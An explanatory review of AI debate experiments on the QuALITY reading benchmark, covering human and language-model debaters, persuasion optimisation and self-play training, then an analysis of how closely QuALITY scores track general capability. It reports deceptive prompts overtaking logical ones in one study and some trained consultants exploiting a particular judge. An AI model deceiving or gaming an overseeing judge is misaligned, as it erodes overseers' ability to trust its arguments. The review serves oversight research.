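Judges who cannot see the story usually reach more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy. Michael and colleagues introduced this hidden-text design for QuALITY in 2023, and later teams repeated it with language models as debaters and judges. Debate does much better in these experiments than in the 2022 studies, where judges could skim the story. However, the experiments with model debaters give little support to Irving and colleagues' explanation that debate works because opponents refute each other's lies. Judges seem to benefit mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers.

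### How the design works

The experimenter takes a question from QuALITY-HARD and keeps two of its four options, the correct answer and the "best distractor". The best distractor is the wrong option that careful readers most often named as closest to being right. Each debater receives the whole story and one of the two answers to defend. The judge receives the question and both answers but not the story.

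The debaters then write their arguments, which can include short passages from the story. Software marks the passages that match the original, so the judge knows they are genuine. After one or more rounds, the judge chooses an answer, having learned about the story only from debaters who are trying to win.

The software checks only the wording of a quotation, not whether it supports the debater's claim. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a family member who looks forward to having plenty of babies. The other says they hope to make money, and quotes the grandfather boasting of the hundred million dollars he has made. Both quotations are genuine, but neither directly gives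 the reason for the journey, so the judge has to decide which debater's interpretation goes further beyond what the quotation says.

Some teams also filter the questions. Michael and colleagues kept only those that every untimed annotator had answered correctly. They also dropped any that the annotators thought could be answered from a sentence or two of the story, because a single quotation might have ended the debate.

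### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The judge began by giving a probability for each answer, and the debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge could then comment or ask questions, and the debaters replied in turn, until the judge ended the debate.

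Each debater could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotation. A consultant had twice as much space, so a round could contain the same amount of text under either protocol. In a debate, the judge would see at most about 1.8% of an average story per round through quotations.

Judges tried to maximise their average score under the rule

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave the correct answer at the end and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who stops immediately with only 10% on the correct answer scores about −3.3. Judges therefore do best by reporting what they really believe, and by continuing only when they expect to learn something.

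The researchers collected 413 sessions, some with people as debaters or consultants and some with GPT-4. All the judges were human.

| Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | −1.20 |
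| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | −1.16 |

Human debate beat human consultancy by 10 points. The debaters and consultants came from the same group and had the same stories and quotation rules, so the protocol is the most likely cause. But the difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, or 0.0487 after allowing for differences between judges). The sessions were not fully independent, because some shared a story or even a question. Judges also had much more practice with debate, because the researchers developed consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates.

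The study did not test judges without help, but their opening probabilities give a rough idea of how they would have done. In 91% of debates, judges began between 45% and 55%. If an unaided judge would have scored 50%, human debate improved accuracy by about 34 points and human consultancy by about 24 (this calculation is not in the paper). The researchers put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because the debaters considered some questions arguable or their official answers wrong.

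The paper's figure that debates were 68% as long as consultancies counts rounds. Debaters wrote more in each round, so the total text was only about 11% shorter (a rough calculation from the published averages). Debate had a clearer advantage in the scores. Consultancy judges were right about three-quarters of the time but scored worse on average than someone who declared 50% and stopped, because they lost points for extra rounds and many more for confident mistakes.

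### Why the judges made mistakes

Michael and colleagues examined the human sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 for each protocol. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Debates failed for different reasons, and a single debate could fail for several. In 46% of failed debates, the debater with the correct answer overlooked useful evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument for the correct answer, and in 25% the judge stopped after the first round, before either side could reply. In 13%, the question or an answer was faulty.

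The researchers find this encouraging because more skilled debaters should overlook less evidence, while more skilled consultants should be better at hiding it. But they acknowledge that the debater defending the wrong answer would also become more skilled.

The GPT-4 sessions offer a weak test of this idea. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and about 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer, and judges were more accurate in those cases (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Replacing GPT-4 with people raised judges' accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Both changes fit the prediction, but neither was statistically significant.

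### Debates between language models

Akbir Khan and colleagues found a larger effect with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debates lasted three rounds, with both sides writing at the same time in each. They limited debaters to 150 words per argument and consultants to 300, which capped every transcript at 900 words. The limits were needed because model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse.

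The researchers also measured a floor and a ceiling. The "naive" judge saw only the question and the two answers, while the "expert" judge had the whole story. GPT-4-Turbo acted as debater and consultant in all the results below:

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Whole story | 92.5% | Not tested |

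Debate produced a protocol gain of 28 points for both kinds of judge. The human figure is less exact because its floor comes from a separate experiment with different questions. The researchers took the human ceiling from QuALITY's own annotators, who scored 89% on HARD questions after reading the story. The researchers expected people to do at least that well on their own, more strictly filtered set.

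Khan and colleagues also calculated how much of the distance between floor and ceiling each protocol covers:

performance gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy).

This was about 60% for debate with a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The figures in the table imply only about 13% for consultancy (this calculation is not in the paper).

Because the same model argued under both protocols and the transcripts had the same maximum length, debate's advantage over consultancy comes from the protocol. But its size depends heavily on the judge: 22 points with the model judge and 10 with people. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge cannot agree with both sides of a debate, but one who always agrees with a consultant scores exactly 50%, so the model judge's 54% under consultancy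 largely reflects its tendency to agree.

The human results come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. In some debates, the judges could question the debaters between rounds, and in others they only read a finished transcript. Their accuracy was the same in both formats. Michael and colleagues had suggested that questions from the judge partly explained why their debates succeeded where the 2022 debates had failed. This result makes that explanation less likely, at least for debates between models.

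Human judges also had a useful sense of when they might be wrong. In the fixed-transcript debates, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges answered 94% of those correctly. A supervisor could therefore accept the confident verdicts and check the rest more closely.

### What happens when debaters become more persuasive?

For debate to work with stronger systems, better debaters should make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues tested this by making their models more persuasive without retraining them or using the answer key. In their most effective method, best-of-N, a model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument. Another model, which could not see the story, selected the version most likely to convince the judge. In a second method, one model criticised a draft and the debater revised it.

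They then ran a tournament between 20 debaters and gave each an Elo rating, the measure used to rank chess players. For debaters rated E₁ and E₂, the expected share of wins for the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A 100-point lead, for example, corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. In each match, the debaters argued both sides of every question, so no debater could gain a high rating by being given the easier answers.

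When the researchers had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, judges were more accurate with the higher-rated debaters. Greater persuasiveness improved the case for the correct answer more than the case for the wrong one. The pattern also held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo acted as judge. In consultancy, by contrast, optimisation mainly helped consultants who were defending wrong answers, and judge accuracy fell.

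Since the debate protocol stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the debaters. But accuracy fell in consultancy, which shows that better arguing helps judges only when the protocol lets someone argue the other side.

The trend may not continue. The choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness more than the optimisation did, so much of the trend comes from comparing weaker models with GPT-4-Turbo. Arnesen and colleagues consider the pattern ambiguous among debaters at GPT-4's level. The models had also been trained with RLHF, which tends to encourage honesty, and they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which makes the judge's task easy under any protocol. Using the best distractor as the wrong answer reduced this problem, because the story usually contained some support for it.

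Longer debates did not help. With GPT-4-Turbo debaters, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Neither side has seen the other's argument after a single round, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that debate works because debaters refute each other.

### Training models to win debates

Selecting good arguments is only a substitute for training a model to produce them. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* described an early attempt to train Claude with reinforcement learning for single-turn debates on QuALITY. Arnesen and colleagues say the training did not significantly improve judge accuracy, and they present their use of a baseline as an advance on that work. The update is therefore not good evidence that either the debate protocol or better arguing made judges more accurate.

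Arnesen and colleagues had more success with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first trained it to imitate debates from the two earlier experiments, then had it debate itself. On each of the trained side's turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. The researchers fine-tuned it partly because the original agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before any consultant had been trained to persuade it.

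The judge's confidence supplied the training signal. Suppose that, averaged over the debates that follow, the judge's confidence in the debater's side is C₁ after one speech and C₂ after the other. Training pushes the model to prefer the first speech with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(C₁ − C₂))),

where γ controls how strongly a difference in confidence counts. The researchers set it to 7 for debate. If the two confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, the target is about 80%. The standard form of this method, direct preference optimisation, would record only that the first speech was better and ignore by how much. The answer key plays no part in the reward.

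The trained debater beat the imitation-only version 82.5% of the time. On 433 HARD questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debater, a highly significant difference. Training changed neither the protocol nor the judge, so this gain came from better arguing.

To find out what the protocol itself contributed, the researchers compared debate with three forms of consultancy. The accuracies are averages over models at different stages of training:

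| Arrangement | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, who has the correct answer half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose results the researchers average | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both consultants' speeches together, though neither has seen the other's | 75% |
| Debate | Both debaters' speeches, with a chance to reply | 77% |

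Judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, but 7 of those points came without either side responding to the other. Hearing a case for each answer added 4 points, and comparing the two cases directly added another 3. The last 2 may come from the replies or from training, since the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. In a separate test, judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which allow no replies, as after two-turn debates. This suggests that the single-turn format was not what held back the Anthropic experiment.

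Refutation may matter more when the debaters are good at it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges rated human debaters 2.5 out of 5 for how well they engaged with their opponents' arguments, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4. A small model trained partly on GPT-4's debates may not have learned to rebut well. Nobody has yet run the four-way comparison with human debaters, so it is unclear how much their replies contributed.

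Training against an opponent seemed to encourage better habits. The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the imitation-only version. The trained consultant quoted less, and 98% of the text it quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. The researchers also tested whether success with the training judge carried over to an unmodified GPT-4o. The correlation between success with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, apparently because some consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

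### Evolving debate strategies

Better instructions can also improve debaters. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, began with 35 short prompts in seven styles, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Over 20 generations, they repeatedly removed the weaker half of the prompts in each style and had a model write variations on the rest. As a control, they reversed the process for a group of deliberately inept prompts.

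The researchers compared two objectives for selecting prompts. The persuasion objective selected prompts that won debates, while the truth objective selected pairs of prompts that led the judge to the correct answer. They mainly measured the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus accuracy on new ones.

Persuasion produced the smaller gap in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The largest difference, 13.94 points, came from the smallest model with three training questions and three test questions. With so few questions, one easy or difficult question can change the result considerably. With 100 questions, persuasion was better by 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, but worse by 1.6 for the middle one.

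A smaller gap also does not necessarily indicate better reasoning. Selecting prompts for their accuracy on particular questions tends to inflate accuracy on those questions, which widens the gap. Selecting for persuasiveness does not use the answers, so it inflates accuracy less. Accuracy on new questions is therefore more informative, and Reedi and colleagues report that prompts selected for persuasion often matched or beat those selected for truth on that measure. But besides their objectives, the two conditions also differed in whether they rated prompts individually or in pairs, and in the instructions they gave the model writing the new prompts.

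The study cannot show whether debate helped, because its baselines did not include consultancy or an unaided judge. It offers some evidence that better arguing can help. In one run, prompts with higher persuasion ratings led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.892, though including the inept prompts probably made the relationship look stronger. Some persuasive tactics were worrying. In another run, deception overtook logic as the most successful style in the last two generations. The questions may also have been easier than in the other experiments, because the wrong answer was the option after the correct one on QuALITY's list, rather than the best distractor.

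### How much of the work do verified quotations do?

Debate's large gains over an unaided judge may come mostly from the text that the quotations supply, with the arguments adding little.

Khan and colleagues gave a GPT-4-Turbo judge only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the side defending the wrong answer more room to mislead. Parrish and colleagues had found a similar but less certain pattern among people with limited time. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiment because they considered this more natural for human judges and closer to how people use language models.

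They also say that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Reedi and colleagues' debates are a partial counterexample. Their prompts mention no system for checking quotations, yet more persuasive strategies still led to more accurate verdicts. However, an arbitrary wrong option is probably harder to defend with an invented story than a carefully chosen wrong option.

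Other evidence is consistent with the objection but does not prove it. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and Arnesen and colleagues' debaters quoted more as judge accuracy rose. The extra quotations may have made judges more accurate, or both changes may have come from debaters understanding the story better.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even though human debaters revealed less of the story on average (3.5%) than human consultants did (5.8%). The amount of quotation therefore cannot explain debate's advantage, which seems to come from who chooses the passages. A consultant with the wrong answer can leave out the line that would expose it, but in a debate the opponent has a strong reason to quote that line. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges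 got wrong and found that the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them.

On this reading, debate helps on QuALITY largely because each side searches the story for passages the other would prefer to leave out. Researchers could test this by giving judges the same amount of text, chosen by a neutral reader, with no arguments. If those judges did as well as judges do after a debate, good excerpts would be enough, and the debate would matter only as a way of finding them.

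## How closely do QuALITY scores follow general capability?

QuALITY scores follow general capability very closely, at least among open models released up to early 2024. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 chat models by general capability and by their scores on safety benchmarks. For QuALITY, the two rankings had a correlation of 88.8%, where 100% would mean an identical order. Each model answered the questions alone, without a judge or an oversight protocol.

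The researchers wanted to know whether benchmarks used in safety research measure anything beyond general capability. If a benchmark measures only general capability, a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice they call safetywashing. They included QuALITY and GPQA because oversight researchers often use them.

### The capabilities score

Ren and colleagues ran every model on 12 capability benchmarks. These cover mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), exam knowledge (MMLU, ARC Challenge and MedQA), logic (LogiQA), common sense (PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and COPA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and a mixture of difficult tasks (BBH). None tests how well a model reads long documents.

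A score of 60% may be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another, so the researchers first put all the scores on the same scale. If model i scores x_ij on benchmark j, its standardised score is

z_ij = (x_ij − average of benchmark j) / (standard deviation of benchmark j).

A model with a standardised score of 1 is one standard deviation better than the average model on that benchmark.

They then used principal component analysis to combine the 12 scores into one. Imagine each model as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. It consists of 12 weights, w₁ to w₁₂, whose squares add up to 1, and it gives each model a capabilities score:

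capabilities score of model i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w₁₂z_i12.

This single direction captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores. It captured 78.3% for 27 base models, the raw versions that developers turn into assistants. A single direction would capture much less if the benchmarks had nothing in common.

Among the chat models, capabilities scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the group average, so a score is meaningful only relative to the other models in the group. Scores for chat and base models come from separate analyses, so a 2 in one group is not equivalent to a 2 in the other.

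A reader of the team's blog post asked why they had not simply averaged the benchmarks. In reply, one of the researchers behind adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, explained that principal component analysis gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models better, but suspected that an average would lead to very similar results. The published figures support this. The 12 benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another in chat models, which implies that equal weights would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or about 70.2%, of the variation. The best possible weights captured 70.8%. (This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that both figures come from the same set of correlations.)

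The near-equality also makes a small ambiguity in the method less important. The formulas describe an ordinary principal component analysis of the scores, but an appendix mentions correlations between rankings as an intermediate step. The two versions would give somewhat different weights but would probably rank the models similarly.

### The capabilities correlation

To compare a safety benchmark with the capabilities score, the researchers rank the models on both and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings. With n models and no ties, this is

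ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. Ren and colleagues report the result as a percentage, so 88.8% means a ρ of 0.888. It does not mean that the two rankings agree on 88.8% of the models.

In this invented example with five models, the rankings differ only in the order of B and C:

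| Model | Capabilities score | Rank | QuALITY accuracy | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1 | 84% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2.5 | 2 | 71% | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 76% | 2 | 1 |
| D | −2.0 | 4 | 52% | 4 | 0 |
| E | −5.0 | 5 | 31% | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

The correlation depends only on the order of the models' scores. If model E had scored 50% on QuALITY instead of 31%, the correlation would still be 0.9. A high correlation therefore shows that more capable models tend to score higher, but not by how many points. A benchmark on which every model scored between 60% and 62% could have a correlation of 1. Ren and colleagues consider a benchmark most open to safetywashing when the correlation is high and scores rise steeply with capability. They give the slope for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but not for QuALITY.

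They also calculated a compute correlation, which replaces the capabilities score with the amount of computation used to train each model. Where no published figure was available, they estimated it as

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would therefore have needed about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The researchers had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. This second measure is a useful check because it doesn't depend on which capability benchmarks they chose.

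### What they found

QuALITY scores correlated more strongly with the capabilities score than GPQA scores did, at 88.8% versus 77.7% in chat models and 90.5% versus 80.4% in base models. In chat models, QuALITY scores also correlated more strongly with compute, at 91.6% versus 77.2% for GPQA.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams designed to measure similar skills, have a correlation of 81.5%, while the capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another in chat models. They treat any correlation below 40% as low.

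QuALITY is well above all of these figures, but the 67.5% makes it look more exceptional than it is. That figure compares one benchmark with another, whereas a capabilities correlation compares a benchmark with a combination of 12. Combining benchmarks averages out some of their individual quirks, so correlations with the combination tend to be higher. Suppose a new benchmark had a correlation of 67.5% with each of the 12. Its correlation with their equally weighted total would be

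0.675 × √(12 / (1 + 11 × 0.675)) ≈ 0.81.

A typical capability benchmark from outside the group should therefore score about 81% (this calculation is not in the paper, and it treats rank correlations as ordinary ones). GPQA is close to that figure, and QuALITY is moderately above it.

The fairest comparison is with the capabilities correlations of the 12 benchmarks themselves:

| Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
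|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.7% | 94.7% |
| PIQA | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| QuALITY (not in the capabilities score) | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| Winogrande | 88.7% | 92.1% |
| COPA | 87.8% | 81.4% |
| LogiQA | 86.1% | 86.0% |
| HellaSwag | 84.9% | 93.7% |
| ARC Challenge | 83.8% | 95.5% |
| MMLU | 83.2% | 93.1% |
| GSM8K | 80.7% | 86.6% |
| LAMBADA | 80.4% | 72.8% |
| BBH | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| GPQA (not in the capabilities score) | 77.7% | 80.4% |
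| MATH | 61.5% | 84.4% |

In chat models, QuALITY follows the capabilities score more closely than 10 of the 12 benchmarks that define it do, including the widely used MMLU. This is striking because the 12 benchmarks' own results are part of the capabilities score, which gives them an advantage over QuALITY.

But QuALITY's exact position in the table means little. Among 26 models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking changes the correlation by at least 0.07 percentage points, so one swap could put QuALITY level with PIQA or Winogrande. In base models, QuALITY ranks above only seven of the 12, and below MMLU. It is safer to conclude that QuALITY behaves like a good general capability benchmark in both groups. GPQA does too, though it ranks above only MATH in chat models and only LAMBADA in base models.

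Unlike QuALITY, some tests used in safety research correlate negatively with general capability. In chat models, a test of whether models avoid simply repeating the user's opinion had a correlation of −66.8%, so more capable models tended to do worse. The correlation was −31.4% for a set of human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Ren and colleagues conclude that tests such as QuALITY are highly susceptible to safetywashing.

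### How precise is the correlation?

A correlation of 0.888 still leaves room for disagreement between the rankings. Rearranging Spearman's formula gives the typical difference between a model's two ranks:

√(Σd²/n) = √((1 − ρ)(n² − 1) / 6).

For the 26 chat models, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a model's capability rank and its QuALITY rank is about 3.5 places. It is about 5 for GPQA and would be 10.6 for two unrelated rankings. A model ranked tenth for capability might easily come seventh or thirteenth on QuALITY. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the more capable of two randomly chosen models would also have the higher QuALITY score about 85% of the time, compared with about 79% for GPQA. The precision calculations in this part are not in the paper, but they use its correlations and numbers of models, and assume no ties.

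The correlation also depends on which models the researchers happened to test. A standard way to estimate this uncertainty is to convert the correlation to

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert the results back. For QuALITY, z is 1.41 and the margin is 0.41, which gives a 95% interval from 0.76 to 0.95. For GPQA, the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.89. The method was designed for ordinary correlations, and a common adjustment for rankings widens QuALITY's interval slightly, to between 0.73 and 0.96.

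The bottom of QuALITY's interval is far above the 40% that Ren and colleagues consider low. But it overlaps substantially with GPQA's interval, so the data do not firmly establish that QuALITY follows capability more closely than GPQA does. The overlap cannot rule out a real difference, because both intervals come from the same models. Testing for a difference properly would require each model's scores.

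Measurement error may explain some of the gap. Pang and colleagues keep the answers to QuALITY's test set private, so Ren and colleagues probably used the 2,086 questions in the development set. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right. The full GPQA has only 448 questions, so the standard error is about 2.2 points for a model scoring 30%. Weak models also score close to the 25% expected from guessing. When models' true scores are so close together, error can easily change their order, which lowers the correlation. GPQA's lower correlation is therefore not good evidence that it measures something more distinct from general capability.

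### Related models

The interval calculation treats the 26 chat models as independent examples, but they came from just eight developers. Eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5, and five are versions of Llama. Models in a family usually have similar training data and methods, so a family that is good at both reading and the capability benchmarks counts several times. Size can also shape the ranking. Among the Qwen-1.5 models, capabilities scores rise with the number of parameters, except that the 32-billion-parameter model is slightly ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one.

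There is no simple correction for this. In an extreme case, where the 26 models provided only as much information as eight independent ones, the interval for QuALITY would run from about 0.49 to 0.98. The true uncertainty probably lies between this and the narrower interval. The base models are not an independent check, because nearly all of them are earlier versions of the same chat models.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem occurs in practice with other safety benchmarks. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools. In one of these benchmarks, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The share of safe records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of 0.85 with its MMLU score across the first nine models, but only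 0.16 across 20 models.

The standard formula would have given an interval of about 0.43 to 0.97 for the first result, and the second result falls outside it. QuALITY's correlation is unlikely to collapse in the same way, because it is based on 26 models rather than nine. But the first result was almost as high as QuALITY's, and its interval did not indicate that the correlation could fall so far.

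Wang and colleagues also estimated uncertainty by resampling whole developers instead of individual models. Across 19 models, the correlation between two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. Resampling developers gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97, whereas the standard formula would give roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Ren and colleagues could apply the same method to QuALITY, although eight developers are too few for a precise estimate.

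### Could all the models read the texts?

Some of the models had context windows (the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once) that were too short for QuALITY's texts. The Llama 2, Yi and DeepSeek chat models in the study accept about 4,000 tokens and the Falcon models about 2,000, but the average QuALITY text has 5,159. Ten of the 26 chat models belong to these four families. The real gap is probably larger, because Pang and colleagues counted roughly one token per word or punctuation mark, while language models often split words into several pieces.

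Ren and colleagues do not explain in the paper how they dealt with this. They used a public testing program, lm-eval-harness, for most of their benchmarks, but do not say whether QuALITY was one of them. Testing software often drops the beginning of an input that is too long and keeps the question at the end. If that happened here, a Falcon model would have answered after reading less than half of an average story. The Center for AI Safety, the research organisation behind the paper, lists the code as public, so other researchers can check.

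Truncating the texts would not necessarily inflate the correlation. The ten affected models are spread through much of the capability ranking, from 5th place (DeepSeek 67B) to 23rd (Falcon 7B). If a short context window had badly hurt the stronger ones, they would have scored below less capable models that could process the whole story, lowering the correlation.

The published correlation of 0.888 also limits how much of this can have happened, because it means that the squared rank differences of all 26 models add up to about 328. If Falcon 180B had dropped from 6th place to 20th on QuALITY, it would have contributed 14², or 196, to that total, so several drops of that size would be impossible. (This calculation is not in the paper either.) Either the cuts did not greatly change the ranking, or the researchers found a way to avoid them.

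The cuts may have done limited damage. Pang and colleagues' annotators judged that a paragraph or two is enough to answer most questions, and the relevant passage may survive. Models can also often guess from the wording of the options. But a model that answers this way is not reading a long text, so its score reflects a different skill. The greater concern is that the researchers may have shortened the texts for every model to keep the comparison fair. The 88.8% would then come from a test of excerpts and educated guesses, not the reading task used in oversight experiments.

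### Which models the result covers

All the models in the analysis have publicly available weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. Ren and colleagues left out most closed models because their testing method needed the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, which is hard to obtain from closed systems, and because some of the testing software did not work with them. They calculated a capabilities score for GPT-4o from 10 of the 12 benchmarks and found it clearly ahead of every open model, but did not include it in the correlation with QuALITY. The analysis therefore leaves out the most capable models of its time, and today's leading models are far more capable still.

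The correlation also depends on the range of models tested. The chat models had between 0.5 billion and 180 billion parameters, and any reasonable test would probably detect such large differences in ability. Among models of similar ability, the correlation would probably be lower, because smaller differences and chance errors would have more influence on the order. Of two leading models, the one with the higher capabilities score may not be better at QuALITY.

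Ren and colleagues also do not report a separate correlation for QuALITY-HARD, which most of the debate experiments used. HARD questions are more difficult, but we cannot infer from this whether scores on them follow capability more or less closely than scores on the full test.

No one appears to have published a replication of the QuALITY result with newer models. Wang and colleagues tested newer models but not QuALITY. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied principal component analysis to 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and found that the first component captured 90% of the variation. This supports summarising capability with a single score, though five benchmarks, two of them in mathematics, are a narrower set than Ren and colleagues' 12. The finding does not show whether QuALITY still follows that score.

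The blog reader who had asked about averaging also argued that a correlation across existing models describes how AI has developed so far, rather than a fixed property of the benchmark. Newer models may be more capable and also have had more safety training, which would make the two appear linked. A researcher could lower the correlation by choosing more models with particular safety measures.

In its reply, the team accepted much of this. It acknowledged that the result depends on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, and did not claim that the same correlations would hold for more capable models. It suggested calculating correlations only among models trained with similar techniques, or even within one family. Separating chat from base models partly does this, and QuALITY's correlation is high in both groups. But the samples for individual families would be tiny, because only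 Qwen-1.5 has more than three chat models.

Some correlations with capability seem to change as models improve. adamk and colleagues note that TruthfulQA scores appeared to follow capability more closely in the models they tested than in weaker ones. QuALITY scores could instead follow capability less closely as models improve. GPT-4o, given the full text, already scored 91.2% in Laitenberger and colleagues' tests, and when many models score that highly, errors in the answer key and a few lucky guesses can determine which model ranks first.

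## Why do reading scores and general capability rise together?

QuALITY scores rise with general capability mainly because larger and better-trained models do better on almost every test that rewards correct answers. Ren and colleagues also tested models of widely varying ability, which made the correlation look stronger than it would among models of similar ability. Shared reading skills and the multiple-choice format may contribute too, but nobody has measured how much.

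### One factor behind most scores

Factor analysis, a method from the study of human intelligence, divides each test score into a part that all the tests share and a part specific to that test. With one shared factor, model i's standardised score on benchmark j is

z_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij.

Here g_i is the model's general ability, λ_j (the benchmark's loading) is how strongly the benchmark reflects that ability, and e_ij is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If the e_ij terms are uncorrelated across benchmarks, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. A reading test with a loading of 0.9 and a mathematics test with a loading of 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72, even if they shared no specific skill.

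Researchers have not always found a single factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in a 2023 study of 29 models and 27 tasks. They treated reasoning and comprehension as separate abilities. However, QuALITY scores correlate with general capability more strongly than scores on most other tests do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if comprehension were largely separate.

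Later analyses mostly point to one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. Zhu examined 96 configurations of recent models (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. The first principal component captured 79.4% of the variation, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Both studies used scores from Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent, but they cover much newer models than Ren and colleagues did.

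A single factor does not capture all the differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents Epoch AI's single capability scale, says the scale predicts benchmark scores well, but that models also have specialities. A related analysis found a second component, "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Zhu tried to predict models' scores on four benchmarks of economically useful work from their other results. Three factors predicted these scores better than one, but the improvement was only about 4% of the variation, and the result reversed with a different family of prediction methods.

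Ren and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate how much the common factor contributes to QuALITY scores. The average correlation of 67.5% between their capability benchmarks implies a typical loading of √0.675, or about 0.82. QuALITY's loading would be about 0.91, after a small correction because 12 benchmarks measure the factor imperfectly. Squaring the loadings gives the share of variation that the factor explains, about 82% for QuALITY and 68% for a typical capability benchmark. These calculations are not in the paper, and they treat rank correlations as ordinary ones. A common factor is therefore enough to explain why a reading test follows capability closely. It does not explain why QuALITY follows capability more closely than a typical benchmark does, but with only 26 models that difference could be chance.

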